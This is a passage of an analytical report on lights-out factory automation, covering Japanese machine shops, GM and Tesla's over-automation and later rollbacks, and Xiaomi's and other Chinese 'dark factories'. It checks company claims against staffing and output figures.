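The number of workers fell from 195 to 39, a cut of 80%. But this count covers only operators and the people who moved and scheduled the work. It leaves out the engineers who wrote the programs and the technicians who repaired the machines, and Jaikumar's argument implies that these people matter more after automation. Minokamo had about one engineer for every machine tool, although some may have designed products instead of running the plant.

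Seiko's Ishioka plant, a less advanced factory on Kemelhor's tour, fits the argument better. It made alarm clocks and other quartz clocks, and its automatic lathes ran day and night all week while a few people watched them and occasionally changed tools. The plant had designed and built the lathes itself, and 60 engineers and technicians designed the products and maintained the machinery. As at Fanuc, the designers were on site when a machine broke. The plant still had about 700 employees, and workers put the finished movements into their cases by hand.

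*Japan's role in a post-Fordist age* (1989) similarly argues that Japanese industry in general relied on learning on the shop floor, whereas older mass production had removed skill from the work.

A larger data set supports only part of this picture. In *FMS in Use*, Tchijov (1989) analyzed a database from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. It covered 799 flexible manufacturing systems in 26 countries, including 167 in Japan and 137 in the United States. Japanese systems did not stand out for variety. In the five main Western user countries, a group that included Japan, the average number of different products per system ranged only from 172 in France to 182 in West Germany. Japanese systems did make smaller batches, averaging 104 pieces against 128 in the United States. Japanese companies also cut staff more, by a factor of 6, compared with 4.7 for American companies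 and about 2.4 for British and German ones.

Japanese systems were also cheaper, averaging $7.8 million against $11.7 million in the United States. According to Tchijov, the main Japanese producers were returning to fairly simple systems, usually with three or four machining centers. A simple system has fewer parts that can fail and is easier to diagnose, which would help at night whatever the skill of the staff. The American sample also included very demanding aerospace work. Tchijov did not measure engineering skill, so his figures can't separate its effect from that of simpler equipment or easier products.

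Jaikumar also saw that unattended running might erode the skill it depends on. An operator who writes a program that handles every problem may then have little left to do. Jaikumar thought managers would have to keep introducing new products and processes to keep their skilled people busy. Otherwise the company could end up with working programs and nobody able to develop new ones.

### American plants in 2002

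In 1986 Casti predicted in *Manufacturing as a System-Determined Science* that within 10 to 15 years factory machines would diagnose themselves and prevent failures. The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002), published just after that period ended, describes small American companies that were running machines at night. Their experience was far from what Casti had predicted.

ABA-PGT, a plastics company in Vernon, Connecticut, had 14 large injection-molding machines that made gears overnight for products such as lawn sprinklers and printers. The machines dropped the gears into boxes for workers to collect in the morning. The company's president, Samuel Pierson, had first tried unattended production in 1974, with two machines in a partitioned part of his factory. He gave up because they could not stay precise enough for hours at a time. At a trade show in 1993 he saw a new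 generation of machines that could, and he built a separate factory for them.

Pierson put the machines in their own building because he didn't want people fiddling with them. "People develop a lot of ways to keep things going," he said, and so they leave the underlying problem in place. He preferred to find a machine broken down in the morning and work out the root cause.

This policy reduces output at first, because a machine that an operator could have restarted stands idle until morning. It increases output later if each investigation permanently removes a cause of stops. Suppose a machine stops every 20 hours on average, which gives it a 55% chance of running through a 12-hour night. If half of its stops have the same cause and an engineer eliminates it, the average rises to 40 hours and the chance to 74%. The policy only works if the company has someone who can find the cause.

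Evans Findings, in East Providence, Rhode Island, stamped small metal parts such as the cutters on dental-floss containers. From the beginning of 2002 its machines ran unattended on the second shift, from 3 p.m. to 10:30 p.m., but only about 5% of its products were made that way. If all the machines had run through that shift at their daytime rate, the share would have been close to half, so most of the work evidently still needed people. The owner, Pete Evans, wanted to raise the share to 30–50% and double output in two years without adding to his 49 workers.

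Evans said unattended work had become harder because customers no longer accepted parts with slight flaws. The machines needed finer tuning, and he was spending $1 million on better equipment and training. He planned to keep the same workforce but needed it to be more skilled.

One unattended night cost a third shop its profit for the quarter, according to Manbir Sodhi, an engineering professor at the University of Rhode Island. He told the newspaper that the small company's unattended running had gone well until it took an order for parts in a costly alloy. One night a die that bent the metal broke. The machine could not alert anyone, and the staff arrived in the morning to find "things all over the floor".

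The story is secondhand and the shop is unnamed, but the size of the possible loss explains why a manager might hesitate. If night running adds 20% to a shop's normal quarterly profit, losing one quarter's normal profit cancels the gains from five quarters, or about 325 working nights. The change of material also matters, because trouble-free nights with one metal are little evidence of how the dies will perform with another.

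### The cost of removing the last person

Large companies had trouble too. Steve Ward, a general manager at IBM, told The Wall Street Journal that in the 1980s he and other managers had expected to assemble products such as computer printers without people. They found that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money". IBM benefited more from spending the money on other things, such as designing products that were easier to assemble.

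The last jobs are expensive to automate because machines do them badly. A worker who remains on a mostly automated line may clear jams, judge doubtful parts and deal with unforeseen problems. Each of these tasks might need its own sensor, gripper and program, all to save one salary. According to Kemelhor, Seiko considered automation profitable if it replaced one operator on each shift, which saved about $150,000 a year. A device that saved half an hour of work per shift would have fallen far short of that threshold.

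### Night running since then

Better communications later removed some of the reasons for staying at the plant. Michigan Public's radio report *Lights-Out Machining*, from the days when alerts arrived on a BlackBerry, describes two small companies in Michigan. One of them, Midwest Mold Services, had 30 employees and made metal molds for plastic parts. Each machine there had once needed its own operator, but by the time of the report one operator programmed several, which then cut steel largely unattended. The owner said he could replace five more people with two machines but was reluctant to do it.

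Lights-out production usually suits high volumes, but mold making is an exception. A shop may make only one copy of a mold, but cutting a single block of steel can take many hours, so the machine can run through the night without anyone loading a new part. Somebody still has to write a new program for nearly every job.

At the other company, Hard Milling Solutions, the last worker turned off the lights at about 5:30 p.m. and left the machines running. If a machine stopped, it sent a message to the owner, Corey Greenwald, who once received one while at the beach with his children. He could look at the machine through a camera, log in, find the problem and load a corrected program. But he could not start the machine remotely, so someone had to go to the shop and press the button. In 2002, by contrast, Air Products already let operators restart its small gas plants from home.

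The unattended machining reported in 2026, in Singh's cells and at Shenyang Machine Tool, still relies on automatically loaded machine tools, as Minokamo did 40 years earlier.

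## General Motors and Tesla: automation that had to be taken out

Assembling a car is much harder to automate than machining, because a car has thousands of parts, many soft or flexible. General Motors (GM) in the 1980s and Tesla in 2017 nevertheless tried to automate far more of this work than their rivals, and both later removed some of the equipment. In *Tomorrow's Factories Will Need Better Processes, Not Just Better Robots*, Harbour and Schmidt trace the dream of a lights-out car plant to Roger Smith, GM's chief executive, in 1982, and see Tesla's Elon Musk as continuing it.

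### The factory of the future at Saginaw

GM lost $763 million in 1980, only the second losing year in its history. Armstrong and Shah write in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* that Smith came back from a Toyota factory convinced that GM had to automate to compete. The company had 302 robots in 1980, and Assembly Magazine reports that it aimed to have 14,000 by the end of the decade.

In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" at Saginaw, Michigan. Armstrong and Shah write that the plan included 4,000 robots. The plant GM built was far smaller. *‘Learning laboratory’ aims to perfect automation concepts* (Kochan, 1988) describes a $52 million project to make axles for front-wheel-drive cars, using robots, driverless carts and vision systems. That budget would allow only $13,000 for each of 4,000 robots, with nothing left for machine tools, so GM must have cut the plan back or counted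 robots at other sites.

Saginaw had 42 workers over two shifts, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*, a project compiled from press reports. But Kochan found in the same year that only the machining area was fully working. The assembly area had barely reached commissioning, and GM had not yet built the automated kitting system, which would gather the parts for each axle. So the 42 workers were either running a half-finished plant or were the staff planned for a finished one. Six years after the announcement, GM had automated machining, which Mazak already left running at night at Minokamo.

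### Hamtramck

GM's larger project was an assembly plant for Cadillacs and other big cars at Detroit-Hamtramck. It cost $500 million and opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 driverless carts.

The automotive analyst Maryann Keller saw robots there painting each other instead of the cars. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* retells her account that computers also sent wrong instructions, so body parts ended up on the wrong cars, and that lines stopped for hours while technicians debugged the software. The University of Texas' *Results*, which draws on a 1991 article in The Economist, adds that some robots smashed into the cars and that the carts often broke down. A year after opening, the plant was running at half its capacity.

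GM had installed monitoring equipment to catch such problems, but it generated more data than the workers had time to read, and they made adjustments too late. If each of 260 robots reported one reading a minute, for example, the workers would have 15,600 readings an hour to read.

Larry Tibbitts, the plant manager, told IndustryWeek that simply removing the unproved and misapplied technology improved production and efficiency, but he gave more credit to the employees. In 1989 the plant set aside an area where workers could try out new designs before production started. When the assemblers first looked at the new Cadillac Seville and Eldorado, their comments led to almost 300 modifications. Designers also replaced nuts and bolts with snap-in fasteners, which reduced the work for people and robots and the need for robot maintenance. The number of fasteners in the Seville's bumper system fell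 from 217 to 34.

Productivity at Hamtramck rose by 65% between 1986 and 1991, but much of the gain was probably recovery from a terrible start. A plant that goes from half to full capacity with the same workforce doubles its productivity.

The plant also kept using robots. Automotive Design & Production's *GM Detroit-Hamtramck* reported more than 1,100 of them in 2001, over four times the original number, alongside 3,377 hourly workers. The plant had cut the labor per car from 43.1 hours in 1999 to 30.4. Its manager credited measures such as employee involvement, total productive maintenance and error-proofing. In 1985 the computers had directed the wrong parts onto cars. By 2001 workers picked the parts, and on 133 assembly operations error-proofing with lighted buttons and light curtains checked that they had picked the right one. Errors fell from 382 per thousand cars to 0.024.

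### The GM-Toyota plant at Fremont

GM had a very different plant in Fremont, California. It had closed the factory in 1982, when productivity and quality were among the worst in the company and about a quarter of the workforce was absent on a typical day. Two years later it reopened the site with Toyota as New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI. Toyota designed the cars and ran the plant, and GM sold most of the cars.

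GM filled its Hamtramck plant with robots, but Toyota did not do the same at NUMMI. The University of Texas' *Failure Reasons* says NUMMI matched the productivity of GM's high-tech plants, while Adler (1992) writes in *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’* that it became the most productive car assembly plant in the United States within two years. About 85% of the people NUMMI hired had worked at the old GM factory, so a new workforce can't explain the improvement.

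NUMMI changed who designed the work. The old plant had 82 industrial engineers, while at NUMMI teams of workers set the standard for each job, down to individual movements, and kept revising it. Everyone had to follow the current standard exactly. Adler, who interviewed managers, workers and union critics, found that people agreed they were working harder than before but preferred the new plant. Absenteeism averaged 2.5%, and more than 70% of the workers suggested improvements each year.

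NUMMI needed 21 hours to build a car, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*, but this is difficult to compare directly with Hamtramck. NUMMI built a small car based on the Corolla, which takes less assembly than a Cadillac, and Toyota had designed it to be easy to make.

MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992) reached a similar conclusion in a larger study of 62 assembly plants around the world, *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*. Plants with skilled, flexible workforces and small buffers took fewer hours per car and made fewer defects than traditional mass-production plants, and the study concluded that they also used new technology more effectively. The study treats large buffers as harmful because they let people put off dealing with faults. This is a difficulty for lights-out production, which relies on buffers. NUMMI could run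 with small stocks because someone was there to respond when the line stopped.

### How much GM spent

The largest figures for GM's automation spending are not reliable. *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, a Tuck School of Business teaching case, puts the cost of Roger Smith's strategy at $40–45 billion and attributes most of it to factory automation. But it also quotes GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, as saying in 1986 that GM had spent $45 billion since 1980 "on the automotive business", which would also include new models and ordinary buildings and tools.

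The known projects, Hamtramck, Saginaw and a $400 million upgrade of the Buick plant in Flint, add up to $952 million, or 2% of $45 billion. Even if each of the 14,000 planned robots had cost $200,000 to buy and install, the total would have been $2.8 billion. Automation also includes conveyors, computers and software, so GM may well have spent many billions on it, but the $45 billion is better read as an upper limit.

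Automation also brought costs after installation. Robert Lutz, who held senior posts at GM, Ford and Chrysler, says in the Tuck case that companies like GM replaced direct labor with indirect labor and huge capital costs. The technicians an automated plant needed cost much more than the hourly workers they replaced.

### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla bought the NUMMI building in 2010 and later assembled the Model 3 there, using battery packs from its Gigafactory in Nevada. In November 2017, Tesla (2017) told shareholders that production of the Model 3 would be "vastly more automated" than that of almost any other car. It had delivered 222 Model 3s in the previous quarter and wanted to make 5,000 a week by March 2018.

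The worst bottleneck was the line that packed battery cells into modules, four of which went into each car. Outside suppliers had built key parts of the first two of its four zones, and Tesla had to take over and redesign both zones. In Tesla's *TSLA Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017), Musk said that a subcontractor had "dropped the ball" and told Tesla the equipment was in good shape. Tesla rewrote all the software for one zone, which Musk described as 20 to 30 years of one person's work done in four weeks. Finishing that much work in four weeks would take 260 to 390 programmers at an ordinary pace, so his estimate was probably too high.

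Musk also explained why Tesla could not simply put workers in the gaps. On the less automated lines for its older cars, adding workers increased output. On the Model 3 line, a machine either worked or it didn't, and working around a broken one by hand was slow because the designers had not allowed for it. Tesla was instead using "a huge amount of people" to fix the machines. Musk had been on the module line at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, helping to diagnose a calibration problem in the robots.

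In April 2018, Musk publicly admitted that Tesla's excessive automation was a mistake, and specifically his own (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*). The next month, Tesla (2018) told shareholders that it had added "too much automation too quickly" and had temporarily reduced it in a few areas. The table shows how limited the reduction was.

| Part of production | What happened by August 2018 |
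|---|---|
| Battery modules | Tesla added semi-automated lines and made parts of the original line less automated; one zone stayed fully automated and could supply 3,000 cars a week |
| Body welding | Stayed almost entirely automated, with capacity for more than 3,000 cars a week |
| Delivery of parts to the line | Tesla cut back automation in part of the system |
| General assembly | Two of fewer than 50 steps became manual or semi-automated; robots still fitted seats, wheels and instrument panels |
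| Extra general assembly line | Tesla built a simpler one, laid out like the line for its older cars |

The best-known machine that Tesla removed was one Musk called the "fluffer bot". It used a vision system to pick up fiberglass mats and bond them to the top of the battery pack. People do this easily, but the robot often failed to pick up the mat or put it in the wrong place, and the line kept breaking down. Tesla then tested cars with and without the mat, found no difference in cabin noise and concluded that the part was unnecessary.

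According to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), the machine needed maintenance engineers around the clock, and Musk said they cost far more than placing the mats by hand would have. His complaint about a single workstation was the same one Lutz had made about GM three decades earlier. The machine had replaced a simple job with a skilled one.

Getting parts to the car also caused trouble. In August, Tesla (2018) described hundreds of robotic lifters that brought components to the main assembly line. Because the line was so dense, the lifters' frequent breakdowns made it much harder to speed up. The multiplication rule for machines in a line applies to lifters too. If 300 lifters all had to work at once, failed independently and were each available 99.9% of the time, all 300 would be working only 74% of the time. At 99% each, the figure would be 5%, although a real line has some slack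 between stations.

The simpler line built cars at roughly the same cost and quality as the automated one. General assembly made up about 3% of the cost of a Model 3, not counting the components, so even halving its cost would have saved just 1.5%. The company would have needed very reliable robots to make that worth the months of lost production.

Tesla's statements differ on whether the change was permanent. In the May letter, it said full automation would eventually resume and that it expected the added labor to reduce profit margins in the meantime. On the call the same day, Musk predicted costs would fall once Tesla removed stations poorly suited to robots. The finance chief, Deepak Ahuja, expected Tesla to eliminate much of the extra labor. He and Musk may have been talking about different stations, since Musk also called some of the cuts in automation temporary.

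### Why the automation failed

The simplest explanation is that the technology was immature, and this fits Hamtramck fairly well. The plant took out machines that did not work, yet 16 years after opening it had four times as many robots and was becoming more productive. Tesla had three more decades of progress to draw on, and its robots could weld a body without much difficulty, but they still had trouble with a soft mat. The state of the technology therefore explains which jobs failed, but not why two large companies built whole production lines around machines before finding out what the machines could do.

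Tesla blamed its problems on moving too fast. Its three module lines were essentially identical, so a bad design in one affected all of them. *Failure Reasons* makes the same criticism of GM and contrasts it with Ford and Chrysler, which were short of money in the early 1980s, automated more gradually and avoided GM's troubles. GM did move slowly at Saginaw, which it meant as a testing ground and was still building after six years. But it opened the larger Hamtramck plant three years before Saginaw's assembly area was being commissioned, too early to learn much from it.

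The lost-knowledge explanation is harder to test. The almost 300 modifications at Hamtramck are good evidence that assemblers knew things the designers had missed. NUMMI is weaker evidence, because Toyota changed the car, the management and the workers' role at once. Tesla had little established knowledge of the Model 3 process to lose, because the process was new. It lacked people who understood the machines. MacDuffie and Krafcik had described this problem 25 years earlier, noting that when a vendor installs and debugs the equipment, much of the learning leaves with the vendor. In many of the more successful plants, workers did the debugging and kept what they learned. Tesla's subcontractor left equipment that did not work, and Tesla's engineers had to learn the system while rebuilding it.

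Haste and lack of knowledge are difficult to separate, because people need time with new equipment to understand it. Together they did more damage than the robots' limitations. Hamtramck and Tesla both recovered by redesigning the product, listening to assemblers and removing a few machines, but kept most of the automation. Musk credited part of the improvement in battery production to ideas from employees, including junior ones.

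### Factory Zero in 2026

GM's Hamtramck plant, now called Factory Zero, makes electric pickup trucks and SUVs. In June 2026 it was in the news again for its robots, which help attach components to vehicles on the assembly line. Weber (2026), in *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City*, reported that GM had installed more than 50 Fanuc collaborative robots there, while other accounts say about 50. That figure comes from an estimate by James Cotton, president of the local branch of the United Auto Workers (UAW), after he toured the plant, according to the Miami Herald's *GM, UAW face sudden high-stakes factory rift*.

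GM was also testing an AI system that inspects every weld on every body in real time. Previously, people checked four parts per shift. In 1986 the plant's monitoring equipment produced more data than its workers could read. With the AI system, software reads the data, but somebody still has to correct a faulty welding robot.

The union argued that GM could have recalled laid-off members instead of installing the robot arms. More than 1,000 of the plant's union members were already laid off when the robots arrived. Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026) reported that GM had not called back any of the workers it had laid off in March, supposedly for a short time. "They're taking away jobs from people," Cotton said in Audacy's *GM replaces workers with robots*.

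GM said the job cuts resulted from poor sales of electric vehicles and had nothing to do with the robots. It said the robots work alongside employees on heavy or repetitive jobs, according to Hoodline's *Robots Roll Into GM's Factory Zero as Laid-Off Detroit Workers Boil* (2026). *No, 50 Robots Didn't Replace 1,000 General Motors Workers*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors automation, supports GM's account, citing the end of the federal tax credit for electric vehicles and GM's shift toward heavy-duty pickups.

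The timing and size of the layoffs support GM's explanation. The Associated Press (2025) reported in October that GM was cutting about 1,200 jobs at Factory Zero because of slower demand and changing regulation. The plant went down to one shift in January 2026, and on March 16 GM laid off 1,300 workers, who were supposed to return on April 13. If each of 50 robots had replaced one worker on the remaining shift, they would account for about 4% of those 1,300 layoffs.

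Weak demand can explain the layoffs, but it doesn't determine who will be called back. A robot that fits body panels may not have displaced anyone in March, but the plant could still need one fewer person on each shift once production recovers. ITIF responds that automating one task does not eliminate a job, because workers do many tasks. That is true of a single worker, but a manager who has automated enough tasks can divide the rest among fewer people. If each of the 50 robots did one person's work on every shift, up to 100 people could have no job to return to when two shifts are running again.

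## Xiaomi's phone factory and what China counts as a dark factory

GM and Tesla struggled to automate car assembly. Phones are smaller and easier to handle, and Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones, appliances and cars, has automated most of the assembly work at a phone factory in Changping, a district of Beijing. Journalists who have been inside report about 220 workers on a single production line, although many articles call the plant a dark factory and say that nobody works there.

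The plant opened in February 2024 and covers 81,000 square meters. It cost 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million), according to *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory* (Shi, 2024). Xiaomi makes its more expensive phones there, beginning with two folding models. An earlier pilot factory in another part of Beijing had made about a million folding phones a year.

### From "key processes" to "no humans"

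When mass production began in July 2024, Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, said in a video that the plant had 11 production lines and that "100% of the key processes are automated". He also said the factory's software could identify and solve problems. A post on the Chinese social network Weibo was bolder, claiming that the software could diagnose equipment faults independently and that the factory could "evolve by itself".

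New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* quotes these claims but opens by saying that no humans work on the lines and that the factory is 100% automated. It later mentions people in gowns and caps in the factory's "war room". BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* describes a plant with no human workers on site. In October 2026 the Indian businessman Harsh Goenka wrote on X that the factory had no workers on the shop floor, no lights and no breaks. ChinaTechNews.com's *‘So much to learn from China!’* (2026) reprinted his post.

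The retellings dropped the word "key". Xiaomi decides which processes are key, and it can automate all of those while leaving the others to people. But Xiaomi also encouraged the misunderstanding. According to All About Industries, the company often called the plant a "Dark Factory" at first and has used the term less since Western media began to focus on job losses.

Official and legal documents claim less automation. Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024), which cites the district government, says robots do "the majority of the work". Xiaomi Communications' *公开发行公司债券募集说明书* (2026), a bond prospectus from the group's core subsidiary, repeats the claim that the key processes are fully automated but gives the lines' automation rate as 81%. The prospectus is better evidence than a promotional video because the company accepts legal responsibility for its accuracy.

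According to the same prospectus, outside partners assemble the great majority of Xiaomi's products, and rising Chinese wages increase what Xiaomi pays them. At full capacity, the Changping plant would make about 10 million phones a year. That is only about 6% of Xiaomi's phone sales, based on its share of about 13% of a world market of roughly 1.24 billion phones.

### One phone a second

The factory's stated capacity is 10 million phones a year, or one every 3.2 seconds. Shi cites a maximum of 30,000 a day, or one every 2.9 seconds. Goenka and BGR both repeat the popular claim that the factory makes a phone every second, but that rate is about three times too high and would mean about 31.5 million phones a year.

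Journalists who visited later reported a slower rate. *ONE SMARTPHONE EVERY SIX SECONDS* (Chiang, 2025) gives the rate in its title and also reports the usual annual capacity of up to 10 million phones. These figures cannot both describe the whole plant, because making one phone every six seconds without pause would produce only 5.3 million a year.

Daniel Schmidt of the technology site Notebookcheck toured the plant at Xiaomi's invitation. In *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, he attributes the same rate, 600 phones an hour, to a single line. But eleven such lines running around the clock would make 58 million phones a year, almost six times the stated capacity, and would need only four and a half hours to make 30,000 phones. To make 10 million a year between them, the lines would each have to run for about 29 hours a week.

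Perhaps fewer than 11 lines run at the speed visitors saw, or the lines stand idle for much of the week. If they run 29 hours a week, a normal day shift could cover that, and the plant would have little reason to work at night.

### The people on the line

Xiaomi does not appear to have published a headcount for the whole plant, and the best available figures are for one line. Zhakiyanova (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory*, reports that about 220 workers oversee a line 310 meters long. Schmidt gives the same figures and compares them with a conventional factory. Because the figures match, both journalists probably got them from Xiaomi.

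| | Conventional line | Xiaomi's line |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 600 m | 310 m |
| Workers | About 450 | 220 |
| Phones per hour | 300 | 600 |
| Working time per phone | 90 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Length of line per worker | 1.3 m | 1.4 m |

The last two rows are calculated from the others and assume that all the workers are on duty at once. On that assumption, Xiaomi has cut the labor in each phone by about three quarters. But its line is also about half as long as the conventional one, so its workers stand almost as close together. If the 220 workers were spread over three shifts, there would be about one every four meters, so the floor would not be close to empty in either case.

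If all 11 lines had the same staffing, they would need about 2,400 workers. The true number could be lower if some lines are simpler or idle, or higher if the 220 workers cover only one shift.

Visitors' reports describe some of what these people do. Zhakiyanova describes them inspecting phones and intervening when something goes wrong. Schmidt saw people cleaning camera lenses under a microscope in a clean room, and says technicians respond immediately to the system's alarms. Huy Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, adds that workers load components into the machines that populate circuit boards and move assembled phones to the packaging equipment. Loading was supposed to be one of the first jobs to disappear from a lights-out factory. The halls were also lit during Zhakiyanova's visit, and she found them "bright, white and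 geometrically precise".

Making a phone takes more than 200 steps, according to Schmidt. If the 81% automation rate is a share of those steps, people still do about 38 of them. But Xiaomi does not explain how it calculates the rate, and a step such as cleaning a lens may take much longer than placing a screw.

Phones that fail quality control create further work, because a person or machine has to find out what is wrong with them. A Xiaomi marketing director told Chiang that 99% of the phones passed, compared with an industry standard of 98%. At 600 phones an hour, the remaining 1% is six faulty phones an hour from each line.

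### Fixing faults in three minutes

The plant has about 4,000 machines that Xiaomi developed itself, according to Schmidt. If each ran for an average of 1,000 hours between stops, one would stop every 15 minutes. A factory this size therefore needs a quick way to deal with faults even if its machines are very reliable.

Xiaomi's software adjusts for some variations in production. In Huy Duc's example, an adhesive becomes thicker or thinner with the weather, and the system recalculates the pump pressure to keep the bond equally strong. At Beretta in the 1980s, a programmer had to anticipate such variations in thousands of lines of code. Xiaomi's system is therefore an advance in running machines unattended, and it gives an experienced operator one less reason to stand beside them.

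A newer system called iBrain cuts the time needed to clear a fault from two hours to three minutes, according to Jin (2026), in *Xiaomi показала завод будущего, который учится и становится умнее*. Most of the two hours was probably spent finding the cause, because software cannot make physical repairs 40 times faster. If a machine runs for 20 hours between faults on average, this reduction would raise its availability from 91% to 99.8%.

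The machine would still stop just as often, so whether a factory can run empty depends on how many faults iBrain can clear without anyone touching the equipment. Xiaomi has not released that figure. *Immersion Day at Xiaomi* (Basnet, 2025), an account of a visit by Tsinghua University students, mentions "automated maintenance" but says only that it reduces manual oversight.

Changping seems to have strong resident skill. Xiaomi developed all the manufacturing software and 96.8% of the hardware in-house, so its technicians can turn to colleagues who designed the equipment, much as Fanuc's can. Tesla, by contrast, relied on a subcontractor that delivered a battery line that did not work. Xiaomi does not say how many technicians the phone plant employs, but a contractor was recruiting repairmen and other workers for its car plant in 2023, according to CarNewsChina's *Xiaomi started recruitment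 for its Beijing plant, HR contractor says* (2023).

### Changing a line to a new phone

Phone makers replace their models often, which makes converting production lines a serious cost. Schmidt reports that Xiaomi can convert a line for a new model in ten hours, down from a week. Xiaomi calls the design of its equipment "platform + module". The name suggests that a standard machine stays in place while technicians swap the parts that fit a particular phone, such as grippers and test fixtures. According to Huy Duc, building its own equipment lets Xiaomi replace components and adjust assembly settings quickly.

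If a line changed models once a month, cutting each changeover from a week to ten hours would reduce the time lost from 23% of the year to 1.4%. At 600 phones an hour, each changeover would reduce output by about 6,000 phones instead of about 100,000.

The ten hours cover only the conversion of the line. Before the conversion starts, engineers have to design the modules for the new phone, write the programs and decide what counts as a defect. Neither Schmidt nor Huy Duc describes robots converting the line, so people presumably do it.

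### Appliance factories

Xiaomi is one of many Chinese manufacturers adopting robots. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, according to China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026). Electronics manufacturers were the largest buyers, with 96,400.

Xiaomi's own air-conditioner plant in Wuhan, which started production in late 2025, shows which jobs are easiest to leave to machines. The group's president, Lu Weibing, said that injection molding and sheet-metal processing there were 100% automated and ran without human intervention "under normal conditions", which excludes breakdowns. He did not make the same claim for final assembly. The plant has also automated 94% of its internal transport and uses cameras and AI to inspect every key component. ABA-PGT in Connecticut and Fanuc had also concentrated on molding and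 sheet-metal work.

TCL, another Chinese electronics company, makes air conditioners in Guangzhou, where it claims to have three "lights-out" factories in one industrial park. It also claims to have 32,000 sensors and more than 2,000 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as inspection. *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026), a report from Xinhua, describes an air conditioner leaving "an unmanned assembly line at a dark workshop" every seven seconds. At that rate, one line running nonstop would make about 4.5 million a year. TCL expects the whole park to make about 4 million in 2026, although it has ten lines and a capacity of 8 million. The report omits how many people work at the park and who repairs the machines.

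The same report gives more useful figures for Gree, one of TCL's rivals. On a 480-meter line for outdoor air-conditioner units in Zhuhai, Gree raised the automation rate to 80% and cut the workforce from over 70 people to 20. Xiaomi's phone line has almost the same automation rate but 11 times as many workers. Part of the difference must come from the products, since a phone has many tiny parts and needs more testing. Even so, the automation rate alone is a poor guide to how many people a factory needs.

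Midea's washing-machine plant in Jingzhou, in central China, is better documented. A "factory brain" coordinates 14 AI agents, which pass orders to robots and other machines. Caixin's *Midea Unveils Groundbreaking AI Factory* (2025) reports that human workers are no longer the primary operators there. According to KrASIA's *Midea’s “AI agent factory” signals a new model for global manufacturing*, the plant still has human quality inspectors, who wear headsets that retrieve blueprints, compare them with images of the part and highlight common errors. The headsets have cut an initial check from 15 minutes to about 30 seconds.

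Some small changeovers at Jingzhou are automatic. At a station that fastens the rear covers of dryers, a camera identifies the model and the system selects the matching program for the robot's screwdriver. A line can therefore carry several models in any order, as long as engineers have already prepared a program for each.

Midea has also tried a wheeled humanoid robot, Miro, in the injection-molding workshop. Miro carries washing-machine drums to an inspection station, and if a drum fails, the software adjusts the molding machine's settings. The robot can also patrol the plant to check on equipment. This covers some of the inspection that operators do under total productive maintenance, but KrASIA describes no repairs by Miro and says humanoid robots are still at an exploratory stage.

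The company-wide results are less dramatic than the factory demonstrations. Spegele reports in the Wall Street Journal article *Here's how robots and AI are already reshaping the Chinese economy* that Midea's revenue per employee grew by almost 40% between 2015 and 2024, or just under 4% a year. This is only a rough check on the demonstrations, because the figure includes employees in sales and research and most of the period came before the AI agents.

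### Operators in the control room

In heavy industry, companies use the term "dark factory" for plants that people run from another room. Baosteel, a large steelmaker, has one in Shanghai where three operators sit in front of dozens of screens. According to Spegele, a deputy director of the site told state media that because of AI, people needed to intervene once every 30 minutes instead of once every three.

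Over an eight-hour shift, the three operators now step in about 16 times instead of 160, so the plant still needs one of them about every half hour. Spegele does not say what the interventions involve or whether Baosteel has also reduced the number of operators.

The Ansteel ore-processing plant is also run from a control center two kilometers away. Both plants are easier to run from a distance than a phone factory because steel and crushed ore move through the same large machines for months, and nobody has to retool the line for a new model.

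The three converted workshops at Shenyang Machine Tool are closer to the usual meaning of lights-out production, since Wu and Hong saw machining continue there at night with almost nobody around. People evidently still go into the factory, though, because the company uses AI to detect smoking, as well as open flames, in important areas. Software that manages energy use and lighting has cut the workshop's monthly energy consumption by about 15%, a modest saving because machine tools use a lot of power whether or not the lights are on.

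### The government's four tiers

China's official classification ranks "smart factories" in four tiers and does not include the term "dark factory", so companies and journalists can apply it to almost any automated plant. *关于开展2025年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知* (2025), a notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other national bodies, sets out the criteria. Wu and Hong give the totals as of September 2026.

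| Tier | Who decides | Main requirements | Factories in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The company assesses itself | Automated key production steps and live collection of core data | More than 56,000 |
| Advanced | Provincial authorities, or large state-owned groups for their own plants | Early warning of faults in key equipment and precise control of key processes | More than 9,000 |
| Excellent | The national bodies | Flexible lines that can be reconfigured; AI in at least 20% of applications | More than 500 |
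| Leading | The national bodies, with an expert committee | New methods of production; AI in at least 60% of applications | 15 |

Factories must also meet a national standard for smart manufacturing, at level two for the lower two tiers, level three for "excellent" and level four for "leading". A plant must hold the "advanced" rating before it can apply for "excellent", so adding the totals together may count some plants more than once. Some of the 15 "leading" factories may not yet have met every target, because selected plants get up to two years to do so.

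In the top tier, machines are meant to sense problems, decide what to do and act on their own. The long-term aims include no switching time between products, no abnormal operating conditions and no defects. A plant that achieved all three would remove much of the work that now brings people onto the factory floor, though preventive maintenance and the replacement of worn parts would remain.

None of the four tiers requires production to run without people. The criteria for the leading tier do include making work "unmanned" or reducing the number of people who do it, but only in business functions such as finance, marketing, customer service and supply-chain management. The notice's 21 performance indicators include labor productivity and equipment effectiveness, but not the number of people on the floor or how long production runs unattended.

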